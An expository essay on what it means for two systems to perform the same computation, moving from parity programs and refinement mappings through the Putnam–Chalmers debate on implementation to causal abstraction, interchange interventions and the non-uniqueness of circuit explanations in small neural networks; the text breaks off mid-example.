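# When Two Systems Perform the Same Computation in Different Internal Forms

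## What it means for two systems to do the same computation

The same computation can take very different internal forms. A pocket calculator, a child with a pencil and a neural network can all add two numbers, but their intermediate states have almost nothing in common. Since about 1970, computer scientists have asked when two programs with different internals carry out the same procedure, mainly because the answer helps them prove programs correct. Philosophers ask what has to be true of a physical object for it to compute anything at all. Both questions come up in the study of neural networks, where researchers can record every internal number and still not know what procedure the network carries out.

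People use "computation" for both the answers a system gives and the steps that lead to them. We can distinguish the two with a problem small enough to work by hand.

### Four programs for one question

Take three bits, each 0 or 1. Is the number of ones odd? The answer should be 1 for yes and 0 for no. Mathematicians call the oddness or evenness of a number its parity, and all four of these short programs find it:

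- Program A keeps a running parity. It starts at 0, flips the stored value whenever it reads a 1, and leaves it alone when it reads a 0. After the third bit it outputs the stored value.
- Program B keeps a running count. It starts at 0 and adds each bit. At the end it divides the count by 2 and outputs the remainder.
- Program C is Program A with the labels 0 and 1 swapped inside. It starts at 1, flips on every 1, and at the end outputs the opposite of what it has stored.
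- Program D has a table with eight rows, one for each possible input. It takes in all three bits at once and outputs the entry in the matching row.

| Input | A's final parity | B's final count | C's final value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
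| 111 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first and last columns are Program D's table. In every row, A's parity, the remainder of B's count and the opposite of C's value all agree with the last column, so the four programs compute the same function. A function is the pairing of inputs with outputs, whatever happens in between. With eight inputs, anyone can check the agreement by hand, but no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function, as Noson Yanofsky points out in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*.

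An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure with intermediate quantities, and many algorithms can compute the same function. A and B have different intermediate quantities, a parity and a count. On harder problems, algorithms for the same function can also differ enormously in running time. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) gives the example of finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. A good method and a brute-force search return the same result, but the good method's running time grows moderately with the size of the network, while the search takes more than exponential time.

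### Translating one program's states into another's

To say that one system carries out another's algorithm, an observer needs a state map, a rule that assigns each internal state of the system to the algorithm state it represents. For A and C, the rule is "swap 0 and 1". It maps A's starting value to C's, and because both programs flip their value when they read a 1 and keep it when they read a 0, the values still correspond after every bit. Swapping twice restores the original value, so the map works in both directions and loses no information.

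The swap has to stay inside the program. *Pondering computation in the real world* describes a small circuit that adds two bits and shows the result on a red and a green light. If the person reading the lights swaps what the two colors mean, the circuit no longer computes addition, even though it is physically unchanged. Similarly, if Program C left out its final reversal, it would output whether the number of ones is even, which is a different function.

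From B to A the rule is "take the remainder of the count after division by 2". Suppose B has counted 2 and the next bit is a 1. There are two routes from here to a parity. B can take its step, reaching 3, and the observer then translates 3 into 1. Or the observer translates 2 into 0 straight away and lets A take the step, which flips 0 to 1. The routes end in the same place:

```
B's count:      2  ---- read a 1 ---->  3
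                |                       |
            translate               translate
                |                       |
                v                       v
A's parity:     0  ---- read a 1 ---->  1
```

Mathematicians say that such a square commutes. Writing *h* for the state map, *s* for a state of B and *x* for the next bit, the requirement is

h(step_B(s, x)) = step_A(h(s), x),

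or in words, "step, then translate" equals "translate, then step". Here it always holds. If *x* is 0, neither program changes. If *x* is 1, adding one turns an even count odd and an odd count even, exactly as A's flip does. The starting states match as well, so the squares can stand side by side, one for each bit, and B's count always translates into A's parity however long the input. A check on single steps settles the matter for whole runs.

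A's states cannot be mapped to B's in the same way. A's starting parity, 0, would have to stand for B's starting count, 0. But after two ones, A is back at 0 while B has reached 2, so the same parity would have to stand for two different counts. B's states therefore hold all the information in A's states and more, which is why it is natural to say that B implements A but not that A implements B. Program D stores no value after the first or second bit, so there are no intermediate states to map.

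This idea is old in program verification. Programmers often store data in an awkward form for speed while still thinking about it in its natural form. In a handwritten 1970 memo, reproduced in *where simulation came from* (2025), Robin Milner described the link between the two as a map from the states of the real program to those of an imagined ideal program. He showed that, given such a map, the real program is correct if the ideal one is. In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Abadi and Lamport (1988) call a map of this sort, which sends states to states and steps to steps, a refinement mapping.

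*Refinement in State-Based Formalisms* (Lamport, 1996) explains this with a digital clock, which becomes an hour clock when tape covers the minutes. B relates to A in the same way. If the count is written as two binary digits (00, 01, 10, 11) and the left one is covered, the remaining digit is the running parity. The hour changes only once in sixty steps, so a description of an hour clock that requires a change at every step would wrongly rule out the taped clock. Lamport therefore lets the simpler machine stay in the same state while the detailed one changes. Another clock in the paper changes its displays one after the other and briefly shows 7:00 between 7:59 and 8:00, so the display alone no longer determines the time. For a simple map to work, Lamport has to add a variable that records whether the clock is in the middle of changing.

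A voltage in a physical machine is never exactly the same twice, so the map has to send a whole range of voltages to the single state 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes this kind of grouping as the common solution. *When does a physical system compute?* (2013) uses the same square, with a physical process along one side and an abstract computation along the other. *Novel models of computation from novel physical substrates* (2026) requires only that the two routes around the square end sufficiently close together. An implementation is a concrete system whose states and changes of state carry out an algorithm, though philosophers still disagree about which maps should count.

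### How strict to be

The four programs pass and fail different tests of sameness. The table runs from the loosest test to the strictest.

| Standard | Requirement | Programs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equal outputs | Same answer on every input | A, B, C and D |
| Paired states | Partner states give the same answer and lead to partner states | A, B and C |
| One-way state map | Each state of one program has a single counterpart in the other, and the square commutes | B onto A or C; A and C onto each other |
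| Two-way state map | As above, with a map that can be undone | A and C |
| Equal states and steps | Same states, same start, same transitions | No two |
| Equal text | Same code, letter for letter | No two |

In the row on paired states, a state can have several counterparts, whereas a map gives each state only one. Here parity 0 is paired with the counts 0 and 2, and parity 1 with the counts 1 and 3. Paired states always agree on whether the number of ones so far is odd, and if both read the same bit, they move to states that are also paired. Computer scientists call such a pairing a bisimulation. By this test A and B do the same thing, since the difference between a count of 1 and a count of 3 never affects an answer. Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, similarly put programs that simulate each other into one class and treated the classes as approximations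 to algorithms.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that none of these standards can be the right one, partly because the answer depends on what a person wants the algorithm for. On an input of a billion bits, B needs thirty bits of memory and A still needs one. An engineer with a tiny chip will call them different algorithms, but a mathematician who cares about the underlying idea may not. Even the usually harmless relabelling that turns A into C can matter in extreme cases, since a real compiler would crash if each new label were as long as *War and Peace*.

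Whether two systems do the same computation also depends on how much counts as one step. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers has a version that divides and an older one that subtracts repeatedly. Most people call both "the Euclidean algorithm", though the subtracting version takes many steps where the dividing version takes one. If the whole run of Program A counts as a single step, the difference between A and D also disappears.

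Blass and colleagues also doubt that sameness is transitive, that is, that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C. Their example is a binary tree with 63 branching points, each holding a bit that tells the program to go left or right. One program walks down the tree, reading six bits. Another reads all 63 bits first and looks up its destination in a gigantic table. Intermediate programs use a table for the first *k* branching points and walk the rest of the way. Going from *k* to *k* + 1 looks like a change in bookkeeping, and few people would call the result a new algorithm. Yet 62 such changes turn the walk into the table look-up, and many people would call those two different. A claim that two systems do the same computation therefore needs to state its standard of sameness.

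### Neural networks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Its input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear rule to the sums. Activations are the numbers that the internal layers hold while the network processes an input. A circuit is a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour of the whole. Nobody chooses what an activation stands for, so anyone who wants to find an algorithm in a network must also find the state map between the activations and the algorithm's states.

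The map may have to use several activations together. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build a small network by hand whose first two activations are max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the first two input bits. If the bits are equal, their parity is 0 and both activations are 0. If the bits differ, their parity is 1, and one activation is 1 and the other is 0. Determining the parity for every input therefore requires both activations. Training tends to spread information out further. In a network trained on a related task, judging whether two pairs show the same relation, researchers could not match the intermediate steps to any sets of individual activations. They found the steps only after rotating the activation space.

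In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a stored list of activations, to compute the parity of strings of up to ten bits. At each stage of training, they treated the activations after each string as a state, and counted two strings as one state if they led to the same activations, because the network would then respond identically to any further input. At first the network grew a full tree with a separate state for each string, in effect Program D's table spread out over time. Around the point where it fitted its training data, the states began to merge, until only a finite machine was left. All 103,460 pairs of representations that merged agreed on every later answer. After the merging, the network was correct on strings up to 10,000 bits long. Program A can handle a fourth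 bit, but Program D has no row for one, so which algorithm a network learns can determine how it behaves outside the training data, even if both agree on every training example.

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, processes all positions of its input in parallel and has no running state of this kind. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) show that a transformer can find parity by adding up all the ones at once and then taking the remainder. It computes the same count at each position as Program B, but it computes them all in parallel, whereas B gets each count from the one before. The transformers they trained on this family of tasks learned such shortcuts, which worked badly on input lengths not seen in training.

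### Swapping a state between two inputs

Finding a parity among the activations does not prove that the network uses it. If Program D also tracked the running parity in a counter but still took its answer from the table, anyone reading the counter would wrongly conclude that the program works like A. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, raise this problem about probes, which are small models that read information off activations. They instead use interchange interventions. An experimenter runs the system on one input, the base, but replaces some internal value with the value it takes on another input, the source, and observes how the output changes.

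Suppose we run a program on a base input, 111, and replace the value it holds after two bits with the value it holds at the same point on a source input, 100. In Program A, this replaces 0 with 1. The third bit flips the 1 to 0, so the program outputs 0, although it outputs 1 on either input without the replacement because both contain an odd number of ones. In Program B, the count changes from 2 to 1, the third bit raises it to 2, and the output is again 0. In Program C, the value changes from 1 to 0, the third bit flips it to 1, and the final reversal makes the output 0. Program D's only internal value is the row it has selected. Replacing row 111 with row 100 gives an output of 1, whereas D would output 0 if it worked like A.

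Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such replacements after which the system and the candidate algorithm give the same output. The eight inputs make 64 ordered pairs of base and source. With the running parity after two bits as the candidate, B and C agree with A on all 64, an IIA of 100%. D agrees only when base and source have the same third bit, which gives 50%. The idle counter also scores 50%, because replacing its value changes nothing. For a yes-or-no answer, 50% is chance level. When the outputs agree after every replacement, researchers call the simpler model a causal abstraction of the detailed system, meaning that interventions on the two have matching effects under a map between their states.

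A network can give the right output on every input without matching a candidate algorithm internally. Geiger, Wu and colleagues give an example of a tiny network that should output 1 only when both of its input bits are 1. Its first hidden number is 0.45 times the first bit plus 0.05 times the second, and its second hidden number is 0.05 times the first bit plus 0.5 times the second. It outputs 1 when the two hidden numbers add up to more than 1, which happens only on the input 11, where the sum is 1.05. In the candidate algorithm, the first hidden number stands for the first bit and the second hidden number for the second bit. Suppose we run the network on 11 but replace the first hidden number with its value on 10. The first bit is 1 in both inputs, so the candidate still outputs 1. But the hidden number drops from 0.50 to 0.45, the sum falls to exactly 1, and the network outputs 0. The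 network and the candidate disagree on six of the 32 possible swaps, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 81.25%.

Although no real input puts the network in that state, the test still disproves the claim that each hidden number plays the role of one bit. The right answer on 11 depends on the other bit slightly affecting each number. A single training step on one failed swap removed the fault and raised the IIA to 100%, without changing any of the four answers.

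Large networks have too many pairs of inputs to try them all, so researchers sample pairs at random. Geiger, Wu and colleagues say that they rarely see a perfect score in complex networks. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same score to measure how faithfully a candidate algorithm describes a network.

A perfect IIA score doesn't show that a system holds the candidate's variables, because IIA compares only outputs. For example, we can reverse the test and treat the running count as the candidate explanation of Program A. If we swap A's parity wherever the candidate swaps its count, the two agree on all 64 pairs, although A never holds a count. The test lacks identifiability here because the accepted tests leave more than one possible explanation.

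## Rocks, clocks and logic gates that seem to compute anything

The state maps between the parity programs were short rules, such as "swap 0 and 1" or "take the remainder", but nothing so far requires a map to be short. An observer could also go through a system's internal states one at a time and assign to each whatever algorithm state fits. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, given this freedom, every ordinary physical object carries out every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state from the present one and any input. Program A is a finite automaton with two states. If Putnam is right, a rock computes parity too, and we learn nothing about a system from the fact that it carries out some algorithm.

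### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam was attacking functionalism, a theory of mind. In the version he targeted, a thing has a mind if it carries out the right computation. If rocks carry out every computation, this version implies that rocks have minds. Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument in detail in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* and then argues against it.

An automaton without input that alternates between two states, A and B, goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A in seven one-minute stages. A rock can be matched to this automaton from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the rock's total physical state, so it never repeats. The rock therefore goes through seven separate collections of physical states, s₁ to s₇, one per minute. We can define a new physical state *a* as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and another, *b*, as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".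 The rock then goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, and mapping *a* to A and *b* to B matches the automaton at every stage. The same method works for any other automaton without input, and for any object whose total state does not repeat.

The philosopher Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* makes a similar claim about the wall behind his back. Some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same formal structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time, so on the textbook definition of computation the wall is running WordStar. A big enough wall would run any program, including any that the brain runs.

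Curtis-Trudel points out in *Computation in Context* that the recipe depends only on how many states the object has, not on what they are like or how they interact. Accepting the recipe would also ruin ordinary explanations in computer science. For example, an engineer would explain that a laptop takes time proportional to the square of a list's length to sort it because it uses selection sort rather than the faster mergesort. That explanation fails if the laptop carries out every sorting algorithm at once.

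### A clock that gets one input right

A clock with four successive states illustrates the flaw. Given the input 1, 0, 1, Program A starts at parity 0, flips to 1, stays at 1 and flips back to 0. An observer can match this run by letting the clock's first and fourth states stand for parity 0 and its second and third states stand for parity 1.

| Moment | Clock | Translated | Program A on 1, 0, 1 | Program A on 1, 1, 1 |
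|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | first state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one bit | second state | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After two bits | third state | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After three bits | fourth state | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On 1, 0, 1 the match is exact, but the clock would have gone through the same four states on any other input. On 1, 1, 1 the translated states are still 0, 1, 1, 0, while the parities are 0, 1, 0, 1. Of the eight possible inputs, the translated states all match the parities only for the one the observer used to build the map. The last state is right for four inputs, since it always stands for 0 and half of the inputs contain an even number of ones.

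Chalmers's reply centres on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. He argues that a claim such as "state *a* leads to state *b*" has to support them as well as fit what actually happened. Putnam's rock fails in two ways. If the weather had changed at 12:03, the rock might have left the sequence altogether, so even the transitions that did occur were not reliable. And if the automaton has further states that this run never reached, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Putnam has matched only what Chalmers calls a trace of the automaton, the states it goes through on one run.

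Chalmers then shows that a slightly richer object can meet the demand. A clock solves the reliability problem because it goes through its states whatever the conditions around it. To supply the missing states, he adds a dial, a part that stays in whatever position somebody puts it. Suppose the automaton alternates between A and B if it starts in A, and between C and D if it starts in C. When the dial is at position 1, let the clock's odd states stand for A and its even states for B, and when it is at position 2, let them stand for C and D. If the dial had been at 2, the object would have gone from C to D and back, as the automaton requires. Chalmers proves that every object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without input. He attributes this to the simplicity of these automata. Without input, a machine can only follow a fixed path that ends in a loop, so an object has hardly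 any structure to match.

Requiring a device to respond to input makes it harder to map its states onto those of an arbitrary program, but doesn't rule out such mappings. Suppose a device keeps a complete record of the bits it has received. For up to three bits there are 15 possible records: the empty one, two of length one, four of length two and eight of length three. Each record can stand for its parity, meaning whether it contains an even or odd number of ones. Whichever bit the device reads next, the longer record then stands for the parity that Program A would reach, so all the counterfactuals about internal states hold. Chalmers concludes that any device with a dial and a record of its inputs implements every automaton that gives the same outputs as the device.

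For parity this may seem harmless, since a record of the bits determines their parity just as Program B's count does. Chalmers gives a more worrying example, in which one machine outputs 0 whatever it receives, and another exhaustively tests whether a number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine is given a dial and a record of its inputs, it meets the definition of carrying out the prime test, although it never tests anything. If minds depended only on automata of this kind, two people who behaved alike would have the same mental life as long as each carried a video camera and a dial.

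Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* answered Chalmers in 2002 with a weaker version of Putnam's result, which covers only a particular run over a finite stretch of time. How much this matters depends on the question. Someone who asks about consciousness may find it odd that parts which stay idle throughout a run should affect what a system feels during it, a worry that Chalmers takes seriously. But an algorithm is a procedure for all of its inputs, so whether a system uses Program A's procedure also depends on what it would do on 1, 1, 1, and the clock gives the wrong result on that input.

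### States with separate parts

Chalmers's remedy is to treat a state as a list of components instead of a single undivided item. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, a rule determines each component's next value from the previous components and the input. To implement the automaton, an object must have a separate physical region for each component, and its transitions must follow the rule for every combination of component values. The squares of a Turing machine's tape can be treated as components in this way, and so can the neurons of a brain.

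With its count written as two binary digits, Program B shows why the remedy works. Reading a 1 always flips the right digit, but flips the left digit only if the right one was already 1. Suppose somebody tries to fake this with two recorders, each keeping its own record of the input. The first recorder's record stands for the left digit, and the second's for the right. The translation is correct on every ordinary run.

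If the first recorder starts with the record "0" and the second with "1", they stand for a left digit of 0 and a right digit of 1, which is a count of 1. If the next bit is a 1, the count should become 2, written 10. But the first recorder now holds "01", which contains a single 1 and so stands for a left digit of 0, and the second holds "11", which stands for a right digit of 0. The device reaches 00 instead because its two recorders never affect each other, whereas the left digit of a real count depends on the right one.

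A more elaborate fake can satisfy Chalmers's definition. If every component copies the complete contents of all the components at each step, no information is lost and the observer can always find a suitable translation. With three components, however, the device triples in size at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers accepts that such a device is logically possible and that his definition should exclude it. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open.

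He also suspects that the definition is too strict in another way. Computers with virtual memory move a stored value from place to place, so no fixed region holds it. But some condition of this kind is still needed, because if one region could serve several components at once, any object that implemented the undivided automaton would automatically implement the one with parts, and the old problem would return.

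Searle had already granted that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the wall, but he thought the main difficulty would remain: "Computational states are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics." Chalmers replies that an object can fit several computational descriptions, and an observer may choose among them, but whether it fits a given one is objective. Both could accept the next example, which meets all of Chalmers's conditions under two different computational descriptions.

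### One device, two logic gates

An electronic component has two inputs and one output, each at either a low or a high voltage.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high voltage means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If low voltage means 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the device is an OR gate. Both descriptions hold for every input, and each bit has its own wire. The same difficulty arose for addition in the circuit with the red and green lights.

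More readings are possible if the labels can differ from one wire to the next. Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, takes a device with a knob, a switch and a pointer, each with two positions, and lists all eight ways of labelling the positions true and false. Four make the device an AND, in some cases with an input reversed, and the other four make it an OR. Stoica concludes that what a computer computes is a convention among its users, and then argues that thinking cannot be computation.

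Even if high voltage always means 1, a device can still be read as more than one logic gate. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir describes a device that outputs 5 to 10 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and something in between in all other cases. If the dividing line between 0 and 1 is 5 volts, the device is an AND gate. If the line is 2.5 volts, it is an OR gate. By adding a second type of gate that is an AND under either dividing line, Shagrir builds a chain of four gates that is AND, AND, AND, AND with the line at 5 volts and AND, OR, AND, OR with the line at 2.5. Whole machines could have double readings of this kind. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022), in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, argue that philosophers had treated two problems as one. In Shagrir's terms, one is how to interpret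 the states and the other is how to group physical conditions into states.

On one view, a circuit's use or context decides what it computes. Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* describes two set-ups in which the same circuit drives a robot arm. In the first, a signal from a single sensor is enough to move the arm, so we would call the circuit an OR gate. In the second, both sensors have to respond, so we would call it an AND gate. Shagrir thinks that the interpretation explains what the arm can do. The philosopher Frances Egan disagrees in her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*. The sensors send high voltages in the first set-up and low ones in the second, and she thinks the arm behaves differently because of how the circuit responds to those voltages.

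Curtis-Trudel instead uses context to settle the labelling scheme. He argues that a physical system implements a computation relative to such a scheme, and that once context has settled the scheme, a claim that the system implements a particular computation can be false. He compares this to an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, who noted that a pile of playing cards has no number until somebody says what to count, since it is 52 cards or one pack. That doesn't make counting trivial, because once a conversation has settled on cards, 51 is wrong. Curtis-Trudel can therefore accept Putnam's conclusion that every object implements every computation under some scheme.

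A forum post, *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y*, goes further and rejects the question. It argues that "a calculator adds numbers" means that a person who wanted to add numbers could use the calculator to do so with little extra work. If anyone who can do one task can easily do the other, it makes no sense to ask which one a machine is really doing. AND and OR are a clear case, since inverting both inputs and the output turns either into the other. A commenter objects that two tasks rarely match so exactly. When they match only in part, the two descriptions predict different behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so it matters which one is right.

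Philosophers who take a mechanistic view hold that a device has one computational identity, fixed by how it works. Gualtiero Piccinini, one of them, regards relabelling as something only the observer does, because it changes neither how the device works nor what it can do. On this view, the table in volts is the full description, and "AND" and "OR" are two names for it. For the circuit with three ranges, he would choose the finest description, the function on three values, since people normally use a device for everything it can distinguish. Critics reply that this is often untrue, since a processor's arithmetic unit has more inputs than most of its operations need.

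Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, argue that, except in special cases, the way a physical system changes over time does not determine which function it computes. They see this as a warning for brain science, where researchers often propose that a group of neurons computes a particular function. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, describe cases where a system potentially computes several functions and there is no fact of the matter about which one it actually computes.

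When comparing two systems, an observer can avoid much of this disagreement by fixing the meaning of the inputs and outputs once, for both. Putnam accepted that nobody can map inputs and outputs as freely as internal states. If two language models answer the same question in English, for example, there is little room to swap the labels on their answers. The labels on internal states are still not fixed, but swapping them may be harmless, as it was in Program C, where the last step undid the swap.

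### Implementation as causal abstraction

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues use the mathematics of causal models to define Chalmers's idea that an implementation must mirror the causal structure of the algorithm. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of other variables. Running the model means working out all the values in order. An intervention overrides some of the rules, for example by holding one variable at 0 regardless of its causes.

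Let L be a detailed, low-level model, such as a neural network with all its activations, and let H be a simpler, high-level model, such as an algorithm. Two maps connect them. The first, τ, is a state map. It turns a complete set of values for L's variables into a complete set of values for H's. The second, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. Write L_i for the model L after intervention *i*, and Run for the values that result from running a model. Then H is an exact transformation of L if

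τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention *i* in the chosen set. In words: intervene on the detailed system, let it run and translate the result, or else translate the intervention, carry it out on the algorithm and let that run. The two routes must give the same values.

This is the commuting square from the parity programs, with interventions in place of single steps. Giving the system a different input counts as an intervention, so the clock fails because it ignores its input. The two maps may leave some of L's states and interventions untranslated, but together they must cover every state of H and every intervention in H's chosen set.

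A stricter relation, constructive abstraction, gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of low-level variables, and no two groups overlap. These groups serve the same purpose as Chalmers's separate regions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the full theory, describes the step from network to algorithm as three operations: ignoring some variables, merging groups of others into single variables, and merging values that make no difference. The construction fails if inputs that produce the same activations need different values in the algorithm, as happened with the map from Program A to Program B.

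### An XNOR circuit inside a small network

Geiger and colleagues use the example of judging whether two pairs show the same relation. Their algorithm takes four input bits, A₁ to A₄, and uses three XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. B₁ compares A₁ with A₂, B₂ compares A₃ with A₄, and C compares B₁ with B₂. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair is equal and the second is not, so B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and C is 0.

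The network has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, two hidden layers of four activations each, and one output, y. ReLU, the non-linear rule in this network, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The first two activations in the first hidden layer are the ones that encoded parity earlier, h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁). h₃ and h₄ are the same functions of x₃ and x₄.

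The sum d₁ = h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it is not, and d₂ = h₃ + h₄ is the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer holds max(0, d₁ − d₂), max(0, d₂ − d₁), d₁ and d₂. The output adds the first two, subtracts 0.99 times each of the other two, and applies ReLU.

| First pair | Second pair | Sum before the last ReLU | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
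| different | equal | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| equal | different | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| different | different | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | 0 | 1 |

The state map sets B₁ to 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal and to 0 if not. It sets B₂ from h₃ and h₄ in the same way, and sets C to 1 if y is 0 or less. The map ignores the second hidden layer, which has no counterpart in the algorithm.

One test of the map uses the base input 1, 1, 0, 1 and the source input 1, 0, 0, 0. On the base, the first hidden layer is 0, 0, 0, 1 and y is 0.01, so C is 0. On the source, the first two activations are 1 and 0. Putting those two activations into the base run changes the layer to 1, 0, 0, 1. Both sums are now 1, y drops to 0, and C becomes 1. In the algorithm, the corresponding intervention sets B₁ to 0 while B₂ stays at 0, so the two are equal and C is also 1. The source 0, 1, 0, 0 would have supplied the activations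 0 and 1 instead, with the same effect.

We can check all such swaps at once. Real inputs produce only three combinations of h₁ and h₂, which are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the same holds for h₃ and h₄. Everything later in the network depends only on the two sums, and the table covers every case. The algorithm is therefore a constructive abstraction of the network.

The definition translates only states that real inputs produce, which avoids a contradiction. No input of zeros and ones makes h₁ and h₂ both 1. If an experimenter forced both to 1 while the second pair was equal, the rule "equal means 1" would give B₁ = 1 and so C = 1. But d₁ would be 2, the output would be 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network's answer would be 0.

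Trained networks rarely keep their variables in such tidy groups, so Geiger and colleagues also allow a translation, a reversible change to a new set of variables, before the grouping. *Causal Abstraction* gives a small example with a network that computes AND. Its two hidden numbers hold the two input bits rotated by 20 degrees, so the input (1, 0) becomes roughly (0.94, −0.34), and neither number represents a single bit. Reversing the rotation gives each bit its own coordinate again. Geiger and colleagues hold that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system, a principle they call "No Computation without Abstraction".

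A translation can also do much more than rotate the axes. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit in which one variable, D₁, compares the first pair of bits, and another, D₂, computes the final answer from all four bits in one step. The output copies D₂, and D₁ has no effect on it, much like the idle counter added to Program D. If we let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, the translation is reversible and the result is exactly the three-gate algorithm. To hold B₁ at 1 in the original circuit, an experimenter has to fix D₁ at 1 and replace D₂'s rule with one that compares only A₃ and A₄. Geiger and colleagues present the principle as a necessary condition and leave room for limits on the translation. Such limits are needed because, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves under mild assumptions, an observer could otherwise map any network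 to any algorithm.

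## Small networks in which every explanation can be checked

In practice, researchers restrict the state map by giving each variable of the algorithm its own neurons, and they look for an IIA of 100%. If these rules are strict enough, only one explanation of a network should pass. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate. Nearly every network had several valid explanations, and many had thousands.

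In their main example, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, or two-bit parity, which is 1 when exactly one of the two input bits is 1. The network is a multilayer perceptron, a simple type in which each layer feeds only the next. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each, and each neuron computes one activation. The training inputs were 0s and 1s with a little random noise added.

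### Circuit first or algorithm first

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its internals. Researchers in this field mostly follow one of two strategies.

The circuit-first strategy is to find a part of the network that can do the computation on its own, then ask what its neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and ran what remained as a separate network. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which this remainder and the full network give different answers, and a perfect circuit has an error of 0. The researchers then tried to label each neuron of a perfect circuit with a logic gate, such as AND, OR or NAND (the opposite of AND).

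The labels have to form a consistent mapping, meaning that the commuting square holds at every neuron, with the gate as the algorithm's step.

The algorithm-first strategy starts with a formula for XOR, such as "at least one bit is 1, and not both". Its intermediate values are the OR and the NAND of the two bits. The researchers search for neurons that could hold these values and test each placement with interchange interventions. A placement is perfect if its IIA is 100%.

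In the example network, 85 circuits were perfect. They had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of gate labels each, or 45,543 in total. With the algorithm-first strategy, Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas, and both passed, in a total of 159 different placements.

The explanations for another XOR network of the same size show how the numbers get so large. One neuron is a NAND gate if the dividing line between 0 and 1 is at −0.003. If the line is at 0.321, the same neuron is a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both bits are 0. Like Shagrir's device with three voltage ranges, the neuron has more than two levels, and the observer decides where to divide them. These choices multiply from neuron to neuron. One circuit in this network had 24 valid sets of labels, and the network's 59 perfect circuits had 114,230 in total. Of 56 XOR formulas, four passed the algorithm-first test, two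 of them in two places each and two in four places each.

### One network, two gate sequences

The blog post *Paper Spotlight* (2025) describes a hand-built XOR network that we can check on paper. It has three hidden neurons, whose activations are almost exactly 0 or 1. Neuron h₁ copies the first input bit, h₂ copies the second, and h₃ is 1 only if both bits are 1. The output is 1 if h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is greater than ½, and 0 otherwise.

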